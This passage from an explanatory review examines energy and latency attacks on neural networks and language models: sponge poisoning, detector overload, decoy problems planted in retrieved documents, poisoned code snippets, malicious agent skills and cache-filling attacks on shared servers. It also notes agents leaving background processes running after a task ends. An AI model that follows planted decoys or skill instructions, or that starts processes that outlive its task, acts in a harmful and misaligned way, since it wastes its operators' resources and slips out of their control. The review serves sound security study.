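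They measured the result by "efficacy", which is one minus the average share of the full computation that an image uses before leaving the network. In a version of VGG-16, a well-known image network, efficacy on small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection fell from 0.77 to 0.01. The average image then used 99% of the full computation instead of 23%, about 4.3 times as much. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection, efficacy fell from 0.39 to zero, but the average image used only about 1.6 times as much computation as before, because most images already needed more than half of the network.

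The attack also cut the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 13%, which an operator would soon notice. But when the researchers adjusted the attack's goal slightly to favour the correct class, accuracy was 81% and efficacy was still only 0.02.

The study did not measure energy, but it considered the delay when a small device runs the first part of a network itself and sends only difficult images to a cloud server. A round trip to the server adds about 11 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10, the device normally sends 5% of images, so the average delay is 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack it sends 96%, and the average delay rises to about 11 milliseconds, a 22-fold increase. On Tiny ImageNet, the delay rises 1.5-fold, from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds.

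In the abstract, Hong and colleagues write instead that the attack "amplifies the latency" by 1.5 to 5 times. In the body of the paper, they get that range by comparing the victim's added delay with the 2 milliseconds the attacker needs to alter each image on a powerful GPU. The range therefore measures how much delay the attacker causes relative to the time the attack takes, not how much energy it wastes. They acknowledge that altering an image takes more computation than the network needs to process it.

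An attacker can save that effort by computing one change and adding it to every image, but the effect is much weaker. This lowered efficacy on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.62, so the average image used 38% of the computation instead of 23%. An attacker who prepared the changes on a similar network, without knowing the victim's training images or exact task, achieved about the same result.

Early exits are not a standard feature of large commercial models in 2026. One likely reason is that commercial servers save energy by processing many requests together, rather than one at a time as in these experiments. If one image in a group exits early, the hardware may still have to finish the others.

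### Filtering out duplicate detections

An object detector has to draw a box around every car and pedestrian in a picture. The version of YOLO used in most of these experiments always proposes 25,200 boxes. It discards those with low confidence, which usually leaves a few dozen. Several of these may surround the same car, so a final step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box, removes those that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

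This step is fast only because so few boxes reach it. As with hash-table items that all land in one bucket, the number of possible comparisons among $n$ boxes is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Twenty-eight boxes require 378 comparisons, and 24,000 require about 288 million. An attacker can therefore slow the detector down by altering a picture so that the detector detects thousands of objects that aren't there. Whereas the other attacks bring back computation that engineers had removed, this one greatly increases the computation in a step that they had been able to ignore.

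Shapira and colleagues mistakenly describe the worst case as factorial, meaning the work grows like $n \times (n-1) \times (n-2)$ and so on. If each round removes only one box, the rounds take $n-1$, then $n-2$, then $n-3$ comparisons, and these numbers should be added, not multiplied, which gives the formula above. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) timed the step in *Overload* and found the same quadratic growth.

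Chen and colleagues tested their attack on a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras. The median processing time was 16.4 milliseconds for normal pictures and 217.8 for altered ones, about 13 times as long. In a test that ran pictures through in sequence, the time per picture rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds on the Jetson, but only from 16 to 54 on the more powerful A100. These increases are far smaller than the increase in comparisons, because a graphics processor carries out many comparisons at once and small numbers of boxes add almost no processing time.

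Shapira and colleagues designed a single pattern that works on a whole video. On a laptop graphics card, it raised the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the speed from about 40 frames a second to 16. The entire increase came from the filtering step, which went from 3 to 40.5 milliseconds. An attacker has to choose between a large delay and a detector that still appears to work. With a gentler pattern, which raised the total time by 45%, they report that the detector still found 77% of the original objects. With the settings used for the video, it found only 18% in a separate test on driving pictures.

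Neither team measured energy. The energy per picture must rise if the processor stays busy for longer, but a camera system that already runs continuously may use little more electricity per hour and process fewer pictures. The danger in a car comes from the delay. *Can't Slow me Down* reports that another attack of this kind, SlowTrack, raised the crash rate of camera-based driving systems to 95%.

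Both teams assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and they altered the digital image without trying a printed sign or a sticker on the lens. A pattern that Shapira and colleagues made for one version of YOLO had no effect on two others, but one trained on all three versions slowed all three. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison in which 11 of 12 detectors used this filtering step. The attack does not work directly on detectors that lack the step, including DETR and, since 2024, YOLOv10. Many systems in service in 2026 still use the step, but designers of new ones can avoid it.

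### Tampering with the training

All these attacks need access to the victim's inputs. Someone who trains the model, or alters it before its owner installs it, can make it use more energy on everybody's inputs. In sponge poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues introduced in 2022 and published in a journal in 2025, the attacker changes the goal of training. Training normally adjusts a network's weights $w$ to make its errors as small as possible. The attacker subtracts a second term:

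$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L(x, y, w) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in P} E(x, w)$$

$D$ is the training set, in which each example has an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, and $L$ is the usual measure of error. $E$ estimates how much energy the network uses on an input. Because $E$ is subtracted, training favours weights that make it large. The attacker applies this extra term only to $P$, a subset of $D$ that can be small. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the attacker is willing to give up for more energy use.

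The obvious choice for $E$ is the number of non-zero activations, because those are the ones a zero-skipping chip has to process. But training works by following slopes, and a count has none. It stays at 1 as a value shrinks from 5 to 0.001 and then jumps to 0. Cinà and colleagues used a smooth substitute:

$$E(x, w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j} \frac{\phi_{k,j}^2}{\phi_{k,j}^2 + \sigma}$$

Here $\phi_{k,j}$ is the $j$-th activation in layer $k$, $K$ is the number of layers, and $\sigma$ is a small positive number. With $\sigma = 0.0001$, an activation of 0 adds nothing to the sum, one of 0.01 adds 0.5, and one of 1 adds 0.9999. Increasing an activation further adds practically nothing. This smooth count improves on the objective used for the original sponge images because it rewards having as many active units as possible. The earlier objective rewarded large activations, so a few very large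 ones could satisfy it.

The attack in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* requires the attacker to change the updates to the weights. The paper describes the attacker as someone who controls a fraction of the training data, which makes the attack sound easier than it is, because adding unusual images to a data set would not be enough. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues therefore class the attack as requiring full control of training. A company that pays an outsider to train its model gives the outsider that control. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own devices, each participant controls some of the updates.

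Cinà and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures of everyday objects, traffic signs and faces. Poisoning could remove almost all the benefit of zero-skipping while leaving the classifiers nearly as accurate. They estimated energy use with a simulated chip, as Shumailov and colleagues had done, and did not measure it on a physical one. The possible damage again depends on how much energy the chip had saved. For the simulated ResNet-18 it would be at most about 15%, but it would affect every input from every user. The attack matters only on hardware that skips zero activations.

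Phones are the most plausible place to find such hardware. Wang and colleagues (2023, cited in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*) moved sponge poisoning from simulated server chips to mobile processors with built-in accelerators and found that it worked there too. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues warn that such attacks can drain a phone's battery.

A survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues includes an attack from their own group that reduces sparsity only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, so an ordinary test of the model's energy use would miss it. The survey also lists EfficFrog, a poisoning attack on early exits that needs only partial control of training.

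### Changing a finished model

SkipSponge, by te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, needs no training. The attacker directly changes some parameters of a finished network so that more values stay above zero. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list tests of the attack on image classifiers and on networks that generate images. Attackers have a realistic opportunity because many developers download finished models from public collections and check only whether the answers are good. But the attack depends on zero-skipping, so on most GPUs the altered model would use about as much energy as the original.

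An attacker can also alter a model after its owner has installed it, by changing individual bits in the computer's memory. Memory chips store bits as electric charge, and a technique called Rowhammer rapidly accesses one row of cells many times, which can disturb the charge in neighboring rows. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* describes EOS, a 2024 attack that uses Rowhammer on spiking networks. EOS flips a few bits to lower the thresholds at which units fire, so the units spike more readily and the chip performs more operations.

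BitHydra (Yan and colleagues, 2025) flips bits in a language model's weights. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* groups it with attacks that make a model generate longer output, so it does not depend on zero-skipping or any other shortcut. All the widely used language models of 2026 that generate text token by token need a way to determine when to stop, and changing the weights can interfere with it. Altered weights can lengthen the responses to other people's ordinary requests, whereas a crafted prompt lengthens only the response to the request that contains it.

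This reach is hard to achieve because the attacker needs a way to change the memory of the machine that runs the model. Someone with that access could also crash the service or corrupt its answers. Making the model wasteful would appeal mainly to an attacker who wants the damage to last, since the answers may still look normal while the operator pays for the extra text. Longer output takes more energy, but for BitHydra the amount has to be inferred from the number of tokens.

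## Making language models and agents generate too much

BitHydra lengthens a language model's responses by changing the model's weights, but an attacker can also lengthen them with text alone. The attacker may send the text as a prompt, plant it in a web page or code file that the model will read while working for someone else, or put it in the instructions for a tool. These attacks exploit the same loop as the sponge examples against translators, but they target models that can generate tens of thousands of tokens for a single request.

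### Why output length drives cost

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, because it already has all the tokens. During decoding, it generates the response one token at a time. The server stores the results of processing earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid repeating that work. It still has to read the whole cache for every new token, so each token takes longer as the response grows.

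Reasoning models also generate a reasoning trace, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Many services hide the trace from users, but generating it takes as much computation as generating visible text.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, give the computation for the two phases as

$$C_{\text{prefill}} = O(L_{\text{in}}^2 d + L_{\text{in}} d^2)$$

$$C_{\text{decode}} = O(G L_{\text{in}} d + G^2 d + G d^2), \qquad G = L_{\text{rp}} + L_{\text{out}}$$

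Here $L_{\text{in}}$, $L_{\text{rp}}$ and $L_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens in the prompt, the reasoning trace and the answer, so $G$ is the total number of tokens the model generates. The model's width, $d$, is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The $O$ notation leaves out constant factors. The terms with $d^2$ cover the work on each token by itself, and the others cover relating tokens to one another. Doubling $G$ doubles two of the decoding terms and quadruples the one with $G^2$.

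For everyday estimates, Liu and colleagues use a much simpler formula:

$$\text{cost} \approx \kappa \, (L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{rp}} + L_{\text{out}})$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost per token, in joules or in money. Suppose a 100-token question leads to 700 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer. The cost is $1{,}000\kappa$. If another 100-token question leads to 18,700 tokens of reasoning and an answer of the same length, the cost is $19{,}000\kappa$, or 19 times as much, and a filter that checks the length of prompts would see no difference.

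The simple formula leaves out the quadratic term, so it underestimates very long responses. It also counts prompt and generated tokens equally, although prefill uses fewer resources per token because the hardware processes many tokens at once. Prices reflect this difference. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-5.5 Pro at $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens, 4.5 times as much.

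### Overthinking and unbounded drift

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* divides excessive generation into two regimes. In overthinking, the model stays on task and stops normally, but much of its text is redundant. In unbounded drift, the task or the model's usual tendency to finish no longer controls the text, and the model may repeat itself or keep extending its response until something external stops it.

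Reasoning models can overthink even when no one is attacking them. The survey cites experiments in which they generated long, repetitive traces for sums as simple as 2+3. It also attributes service disruptions around the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to heavy traffic and an underestimate of how much computation the reasoning would take. This explanation is plausible but poorly supported, because the survey's only source for it is a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's website.

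Drift can sustain itself because each token depends on the text before it. Once a model has repeated a passage, the repetition becomes part of the text it uses to predict what comes next. The survey cites a 2022 study in which the probability of generating the same content again rose rapidly after the first repetition. Other research suggests that models default to repeating text when they have no likely continuation.

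The regimes are harder to tell apart in attacks. An attacker may plant an unrelated problem in a document, and the model may solve it, stop normally and answer the user's question. Most of the text the model generates is then unrelated to the user's task, yet the survey lists the attack under overthinking. Whether the model stops by itself matters more to an operator, because drift tends to continue until it reaches the software's limit.

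### Putting off the end of the text

At every step, a language model gives some probability to the end-of-text token, which ends the response. If this probability were always $p$, the average length of a response would be

$$\frac{1}{p}$$

so lowering $p$ from 1 in 400 to 1 in 4,000 would raise the average from 400 tokens to 4,000. In reality the probability is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and much higher once the answer is complete, but the aim of many attacks is the same: to keep it low everywhere.

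Engorgio, which Jianshuo Dong and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known example. The attacker uses a model's parameters to calculate which prompt will make the end-of-text token least likely. Two later papers found it much weaker than their own attacks, though both teams had an interest in that result. When Liu and colleagues sent Engorgio prompts to ten models without using those models' internals, average responses ranged from 282 to 731 tokens, shorter than the 1,158 tokens for ordinary factual questions. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, treated it as a white-box attack and found responses 1.2 to 3.6 times as long as normal on three reasoning models. They argue that such attacks are unstable because a model picks each token partly at random, and one unexpected token can divert the response from the text the attacker optimised the prompt for.

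*DRAINCODE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to attack programming assistants, and is one of the few studies of language models that measured energy use in joules. Many assistants search a collection of existing code for relevant snippets and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker adds a short, meaningless comment to snippets in that collection. When a programmer who uses the collection later sends an ordinary request, the assistant adds a poisoned snippet to the prompt.

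The search for the comment minimises the average probability of stopping over the $N$ generated tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^{\text{EOS}}$$

where $f_i^{\text{EOS}}$ is the probability of the end-of-text token at position $i$. A second term favours varied text over repetition, and a constraint keeps the rest of the model's output close to normal so that the code still works. The attacker can't know what programmers will ask, so another language model writes plausible unfinished code to stand in for their requests during the search.

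Wang and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. RepoEval contains 373 tasks in which the model completes a function within a larger project, and Odex contains 945 shorter programming problems. The table gives averages per task, and its energy figures cover only the GPU.

| Task set | Model | Output tokens, normal → attacked | GPU energy, normal → attacked | Rise in energy |
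|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoEval | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 314 → 1,024 | 3,350 → 8,532 J | 2.5× |
| RepoEval | CodeQwen 7B | 457 → 995 | 5,511 → 8,227 J | 1.5× |
| RepoEval | InternLM2 7B | 352 → 849 | 5,007 → 8,014 J | 1.6× |
| RepoEval | Llama 3 8B | 331 → 722 | 4,035 → 8,116 J | 2.0× |
| Odex | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 83 → 890 | 734 → 8,086 J | 11.0× |
| Odex | CodeQwen 7B | 37 → 866 | 472 → 7,547 J | 16.0× |
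| Odex | InternLM2 7B | 86 → 997 | 2,440 → 8,854 J | 3.6× |
| Odex | Llama 3 8B | 48 → 852 | 610 → 8,007 J | 13.1× |

The smallest of the eight energy increases is 49%, for CodeQwen on RepoEval, although the abstract gives the increase as "up to" 49%.

Under attack, every model used between 7,500 and 8,900 joules per task, regardless of its normal use. The researchers had capped output at 1,024 tokens, and most of the attacked responses came close to the cap. The relative increase in energy therefore depends mainly on how short the normal answer was. CodeQwen's 16-fold rise on Odex was so large because its normal answers had only 37 tokens.

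The extra energy again came from running for longer. DeepSeek-Coder's RepoEval tasks took 43 seconds instead of 15, while the GPU's average power, calculated by dividing energy by time, fell slightly from about 220 watts to 198. The model still solved nearly as many tasks (31.9% instead of 33.1%) because the extra code consisted of functions that were never called.

These joule figures would overstate the energy use of a busy commercial service. They work out to about 8 joules per generated token, whereas Chung and colleagues measured about 0.15 joules per token in ordinary conversation with a model more than four times the size. Wang and colleagues presumably ran one task at a time, while a busy server shares each pass through the model's weights among many requests. Different hardware may also explain some of the gap.

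The attacker needs the weights of the model that the victim uses, or at least of a similar one. When Wang and colleagues optimised the comment on one model and tried it on another, the RepoEval responses were longer in all twelve pairings. But in four of them, the GPU used less energy than without an attack, even though it ran for longer. Wang and colleagues don't explain this, and it contradicts the claim in their summary that energy rose by at least 70% in such cases. For one pairing, the average power was half that of the normal run, so the conditions of the two measurements may have differed.

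### Prolonging the reasoning

Reasoning models give an attacker another approach. Their traces often contain passages in which the model checks a step or tries an alternative, and each of these can lead to more text. Miao and colleagues try to produce such passages by placing an optimised string of 20 tokens before an ordinary question. They optimise the string for three effects:

- The response should begin with a short phrase that expresses doubt.
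- Later passages of checking should stay strongly connected to that phrase, which the researchers measure through the model's attention values (the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one).
- The model's predictions should stay uncertain, because they normally become more certain as it approaches an answer.

They call the resulting pattern in the generated text "self-doubt", though it isn't evidence of a state of mind. Targeting a short opening phrase makes the search easier than specifying thousands of tokens in advance.

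The headline result is for R1-7B, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, whose output on school-level maths problems rose 31.5-fold. Its average response grew from 424 tokens to 13,346, and the time taken rose from 4.7 to 105 seconds. Output on the same problems rose much less for other models, 7.8-fold for gpt-oss-20b and 3.3-fold for QwQ-32B. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is weaker on models that don't generate an explicit reasoning trace.

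R1-7B's accuracy also fell, from 99% to 70% on the school problems and from 92.5% to 16% on a harder set, mainly because many responses reached the length limit before giving a final answer. A user would notice this, unlike the small loss of accuracy in the poisoned code tasks. The researchers also developed a version that doesn't need the model's gradients. It increased R1-7B's output up to 18.5-fold, but it appears to need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't disclose for hidden reasoning.

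Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write puzzles that make other models reason for a long time. Such training normally involves trying each puzzle on a victim model and rewarding the ones that take longest, so it slows down as the puzzles improve. In one test, the time for a single trial rose from 23 to 191 seconds.

They avoided this by predicting the length of the response without generating it. An openly available model processes the puzzle once, and a small additional network uses its internal values to estimate how long the reasoning trace would be. They report that each estimate takes about 0.2 milliseconds. For puzzles outside the predictor's training data, the estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the real lengths, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were almost as accurate for a different model. The estimates are far from exact, but training only requires estimating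 which of several puzzles is likely to take longer. An additional reward for variety stopped the puzzle-writer from producing the same puzzle every time.

The researchers tried the puzzles on ten models, including three commercial ones: Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. With prompts limited to 256 tokens, the average response had 18,759 tokens, counting both reasoning and answer. They describe this as six to seven times the length of responses to benign questions, a figure that depends heavily on which benign questions they chose:

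| Prompts | Average tokens generated | Trained puzzles (18,759) compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 1,158 | 16.2× |
| Everyday reasoning questions | 4,267 | 4.4× |
| Competition maths problems | 11,926 | 1.6× |
| Puzzles from a language model without special training | 13,904 | 1.3× |

The figure of six to seven comes from averaging the two easiest sets. Competition maths problems sent without hostile intent cause nearly two-thirds as much generation as the attack. The training increased generation by only about a third over what an attacker could get by asking an ordinary language model for hard puzzles.

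Results also varied more between models than between methods. On the same puzzles, Claude 4.5 generated 24,701 tokens, GPT-5 generated 6,783, and Kimi K2, which the researchers class as a model without a separate reasoning phase, generated only 2,688. Nemotron 3 generated about 32,500 tokens for almost every puzzle in the version with shorter prompts. This uniformity suggests that it had reached the length limit, as the German and Russian translators probably did in the sponge experiments.

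Liu and colleagues put particular emphasis on the amplification ratio, which is the number of generated tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens:

$$A = \frac{L_{\text{rp}} + L_{\text{out}}}{L_{\text{in}}}$$

The 18,759 tokens and the ratio of 286.7 that appear together in the abstract come from different versions of the attack. The version with the 286.7 ratio used prompts averaging 60 tokens and produced 17,096. The version that produced 18,759 used prompts of 181 tokens, and its ratio was only 104. By the simple cost formula, each request costs the provider $17{,}156\kappa$ with the short prompts and $18{,}940\kappa$ with the longer ones, so the version with the lower ratio does more damage. The researchers argue that the shortest possible prompt is best for an attacker, but their proof assumes that every prompt produces a response of the maximum length. The ratio is still useful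 when an attacker pays for each prompt token, though prompt length hardly matters on a flat-rate subscription.

### Decoys in retrieved documents

In the attacks on reasoning described so far, the attacker sends the prompt. In a paper first posted in February 2025 and later updated with newer models, Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which an innocent user sends the prompt and the attacker controls only a document that the application retrieves, such as a web page. The document contains a decoy, an unrelated problem that takes many steps to solve, along with a reason for the model to solve it. The user sees a normal answer, while the application's owner pays for the hidden reasoning.

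Problems that are hard for people don't necessarily make good decoys. Three reasoning models averaged 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that long tasks with many small, checkable steps produce the longest traces, because the model can find an error and go back. As decoys, they mostly used Markov decision processes, which are planning problems that require repeated calculations of expected reward.

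They tested nine models on several sets of questions. OpenAI's o1 used 13 times as many reasoning tokens on general factual questions and 46 times as many on reading-comprehension questions. The decoy added about 7,000 tokens in both cases, but the factual questions normally took 570 reasoning tokens and the reading questions only 160, which explains almost all of the difference between the multiples. Accuracy hardly changed, and human checkers confirmed that the answers didn't mention the decoy.

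A 13-fold rise in reasoning is also not a 13-fold rise in cost. For the factual questions, the application gave the model a whole encyclopedia article, which made the prompt about 7,270 tokens long. Adding up all the tokens gives

$$\frac{7{,}600 + 7{,}150 + 70}{7{,}270 + 570 + 70} = \frac{14{,}820}{7{,}910} \approx 1.9$$

so by the simple formula the cost less than doubled. If a generated token costs 4.5 times as much as a prompt token, the increase is about fourfold. The same calculation for the reading questions, which came with short passages, gives a 23-fold rise even when all tokens cost the same.

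The decoys worked less well on some models for some tasks. They lengthened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 20-fold on the reading questions but at most doubled it on long stories that required several steps of inference. Decoys tailored to the document worked better than a general one. In a smaller test of 50 questions, they raised GPT-5's reasoning tokens up to 27.7-fold, compared with 6.4-fold for the general decoy.

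Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, GPT-5 used 3,610 reasoning tokens on factual questions, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini, and Anthropic's Fable 5 used 2.3 times as many as Claude 3.7. But o1, which came out before o3-mini, used 7,150, so the trend depends on which model the comparison starts with. Kumar and colleagues also don't report how many tokens Fable 5 uses without an attack, so it may reason for longer about everything.

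Attacks have been much less effective when rival teams tested them. Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on o1 and found that it increased reasoning tokens by only 12%. Miao and colleagues tried four versions of the decoy attack on maths questions, and output ranged from half to seven times the normal amount. Each team tunes its own attack to the models and tasks in its experiments and has little reason to do the same for a competitor's. A published increase is therefore better evidence of what an attack can do in one setting than of what it would do in another.

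### Costs that build up in agents

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. The model requests an action, and software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next request. That text keeps growing even if the model writes very little.

Suppose the agent starts with $B$ tokens of instructions and each round adds $m$ tokens. Over $T$ calls to the model, the total input is

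$$T B + m \, \frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

The second part grows in the same way as the comparisons in the hash-table attack. With 10,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 new tokens per round, two calls read 21,000 tokens in total and twenty calls read 390,000, so ten times as many calls take nearly nineteen times as much input. The token count overstates the computation when the server keeps the key-value cache between calls, because the server has to process only the new tokens, though it still has to store and read the cached data for the rest.

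Kumar and colleagues tested decoys on three coding agents, placing them in project descriptions, code or skill files, which teach an agent a particular task. Skill files had the largest effect. Reasoning tokens rose 4.3-fold for OpenAI's Codex, 2.8-fold for Anthropic's Claude Code and 12.7-fold for OpenCode, an open-source agent. The abstract gives a maximum of 17-fold, which doesn't match the detailed results. The agents' programs passed all their tests.

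Reasoning tokens alone are a poor measure of the damage here. Codex used about 600 more than normal, but its other output grew by more than 7,000 tokens because it wrote extra files to work out the decoy. Claude Code showed the same pattern. OpenCode instead produced thousands of extra reasoning tokens and hardly any other output.

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built the attack into a skill for OpenClaw, an agent for which anyone can publish skills. The skill retrieves information for the user but first requires the agent to complete a fake verification procedure with several stages. At each stage the agent has to supply a long, useless sequence of numbers, and a small program that comes with the skill rejects incomplete sequences and makes the agent try again. After the last stage, the program releases the correct information. With $L$ numbers per sequence and $T_{\max}$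 stages, the agent has to supply at least $L \times T_{\max}$ numbers. The most demanding version used five stages of 2,000 numbers each, or 10,000 in total.

Earlier experiments in simplified simulations had found that malicious tools can cause long chains of calls. Dong, Lu and colleagues ran a complete installation of OpenClaw with three commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The median total of input tokens was 2.74 to 16.4 times that of normal requests, depending on the model and the version of the skill.

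Some models wrote out the numbers as instructed. Others wrote a short program to generate them, which avoided much of the intended output but still required calls, and each call meant reading the accumulated text again. Some used many tokens on failed attempts and repairs, so a run could use a lot of tokens even if it never produced an answer. Dong, Lu and colleagues didn't measure how much each part of the procedure contributed, so it is unclear from the experiment whether the sequences, the stages or the retries used the most tokens. They also didn't measure energy use, only tokens.

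How much the user notices depends on the interface. A chat window may show every tool call, while a terminal may show only brief progress messages. A scheduled agent may show nothing until the bill arrives. Scheduled runs could also repeat the waste many times, but the researchers switched them off to protect their own budget, so this part of the threat is untested. OpenClaw also includes the instructions for every enabled skill in every call to the model, so a skill with long instructions adds to the cost even if the agent never uses it.

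*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes LeechHijack, a 2025 attack that adds the attacker's own tasks to an agent's work while the agent's output still looks normal. This is closer to theft than to sabotage, since the attacker gets useful computation that the victim pays for. The attacker therefore has a reason to keep the extra load small enough to escape notice.

CORBA, another attack from 2025, targets groups of agents that send one another messages. It uses a message that causes each agent to pass it on, so the agents keep generating text. If every agent sent the message to two others, one message would become 1,024 after ten rounds, although a small group of agents or a limit on messages would slow this growth. Limiting the length of each response would not stop the attack, because it doesn't depend on any single response being long.

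Agents can also waste resources after they have finished a task. According to the survey, agents with access to an operating system, including OpenClaw and Claude Code, may start background processes without setting a condition for ending them. These processes can keep using the processor after the model stops generating output, so token counts don't include that use. This can happen without an attacker, when an agent starts a monitoring program and nobody tells it to stop.

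## Whether one user's waste harms the others on a shared server

Few of the experiments on language models checked whether an attack affected the server's other customers. Two papers first posted in February 2026 did, and their results seem to conflict. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found that ordinary users waited only about 3 to 5.7% longer for a response to begin when half to three-quarters of the requests were hostile. (This Zhejiang University group is not the one behind *DRAINCODE*.) Liu and colleagues simulated a server that received puzzles from their trained puzzle-writer. Hostile requests made up only 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests served per minute.

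The results differ mainly because the two servers share their GPUs among requests in different ways, and because one had room to spare.

### Static and continuous batching

Servers run requests in groups so that many can share each pass through the model's weights. In static batching, the server waits for every request in a group to finish before starting the next group, so a request that finishes early leaves its place empty until then. In continuous batching, the server updates the group after every step, so a waiting request can take a place as soon as one is free. According to *Where the Savings Go* (2026), a paper on shared caches, mainstream serving programs schedule in steps and never idle while work is waiting.

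Suppose a server has three places and generates one token per step for each request in the group. Five requests arrive together, in this order:

| Request | Tokens | Steps with static batching | Steps with continuous batching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 20 | 1–20 | 1–20 |
| A | 2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| B | 3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| C | 2 | 21–22 | 3–4 |
| D | 3 | 21–23 | 4–6 |

With static batching, C and D wait 20 steps for the long request to finish, while with continuous batching C waits two steps for A's place and D waits three for B's. If the long request generated 2,000 tokens, the wait under static batching would grow to 2,000 steps, but the waits under continuous batching would still be two and three. The long request still delays others because it occupies one of the three places for as long as it runs. Without it, C could have started immediately.

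### A server with room to spare

Wang and colleagues used vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, to run the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on one GPU, processing requests in groups of 16. The hostile requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that makes a model repeat itself. The 3 to 5.7% increase is in the time to first token, how long a user waits before the response begins.

The researchers explain the result with a proposition about a single hostile request on a server with $B$ places. It increases an ordinary user's average wait by at most

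$$\frac{T_{\text{prefill}}}{B}$$

where $T_{\text{prefill}}$ is the time the server needs to process the hostile prompt. If that takes 100 milliseconds and there are 16 places, the increase is at most 6.25 milliseconds. The length of the hostile response doesn't appear in the formula. Once the server has processed the prompt, the request holds one place, and other users keep passing through the remaining $B - 1$, as in the timeline.

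The proposition has two conditions. The server must have spare memory, and its load must be stable:

$$\rho < 1 - \frac{1}{B}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the server's capacity in use. With 16 places the limit is about 94%, meaning the ordinary requests must fit into 15 places. If hostile requests held 12 of the 16 places, by the same logic the ordinary ones would have to fit into the other four, so the server would already need to be lightly loaded. The formal statement doesn't cover that case, although the experiment included it. Wang and colleagues describe their propositions as explanatory models, not universal guarantees.

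The experiment probably met the memory condition easily, because in separate measurements by the same team, 16 simultaneous requests filled at most about 9% of the key-value cache.

Once users' responses had begun, each token took about 5 milliseconds longer, or roughly 7%, because the GPU reads the cached text of all running requests at every step, and long responses give it more to read. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found a similar effect with harmless traffic. Mixing eight long requests with 40 short ones slowed the short ones by 2 to 7% at the median. This was a mild test, since the long requests had only 800 tokens.

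Continuous batching alone protects less against a very long prompt, which can keep the GPU busy while everyone else's text stops. Serving programs therefore split long prompts into pieces of, for example, 512 tokens and process each piece alongside other users' tokens. Other users then keep receiving text, but the prompt still takes up just as much memory.

### When the memory fills

The cached text of a request grows with every token, and the server normally keeps it until the request ends. A few long responses can therefore use up the memory even if the group still has free places.

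Suppose the cache can hold 100,000 tokens and the running requests take up 98,000. The next request in the queue needs 3,000, and behind it are twenty that need 500 each. Four of the small requests would fit, but vLLM by default admits requests in order of arrival, so all twenty wait until the large one fits. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking, and it can happen while the GPU has computing capacity to spare.

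The running requests also need more memory for each new token. When memory runs out, vLLM interrupts the request it admitted most recently and puts it at the front of the queue. The current version deletes the interrupted request's cached text, so the server must later reprocess the prompt and everything generated so far. A few extra tokens from an attacker may therefore be enough to make the server reprocess thousands. In theory this work can grow with the square of the text's length, though Wang and colleagues note that common optimisations reduce it.

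The researchers designed an attack, Fill and Squeeze, that exploits both problems. The attacker first fills the cache with requests that produce long responses, then keeps it nearly full with smaller requests, so the server repeatedly interrupts and redoes other users' work. Attackers can't see the cache, but they can estimate how full it is from how quickly their own responses arrive. The researchers tested the attack only on their own machines.

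The table shows ordinary users' average wait for a first token on vLLM, with the number of interruptions in brackets. ExtendAttack is an older method that gives a model many small, pointless decoding tasks. Fill and Squeeze can use either ExtendAttack or plain-text requests to produce the long responses.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s (0) | 0.13 s (0) | 0.08 s (0) |
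| Engorgio | 0.12 s (0) | 0.13 s (0) | 0.10 s (0) |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s (1,104) | 3.46 s (3,414) | 1.07 s (89) |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s (538) | 10.55 s (3,179) | 13.29 s (773) |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain text | 11.05 s (618) | 97.83 s (1,367) | 5.31 s (1,098) |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 s (524) | 104.50 s (1,380) | 16.08 s (506) |

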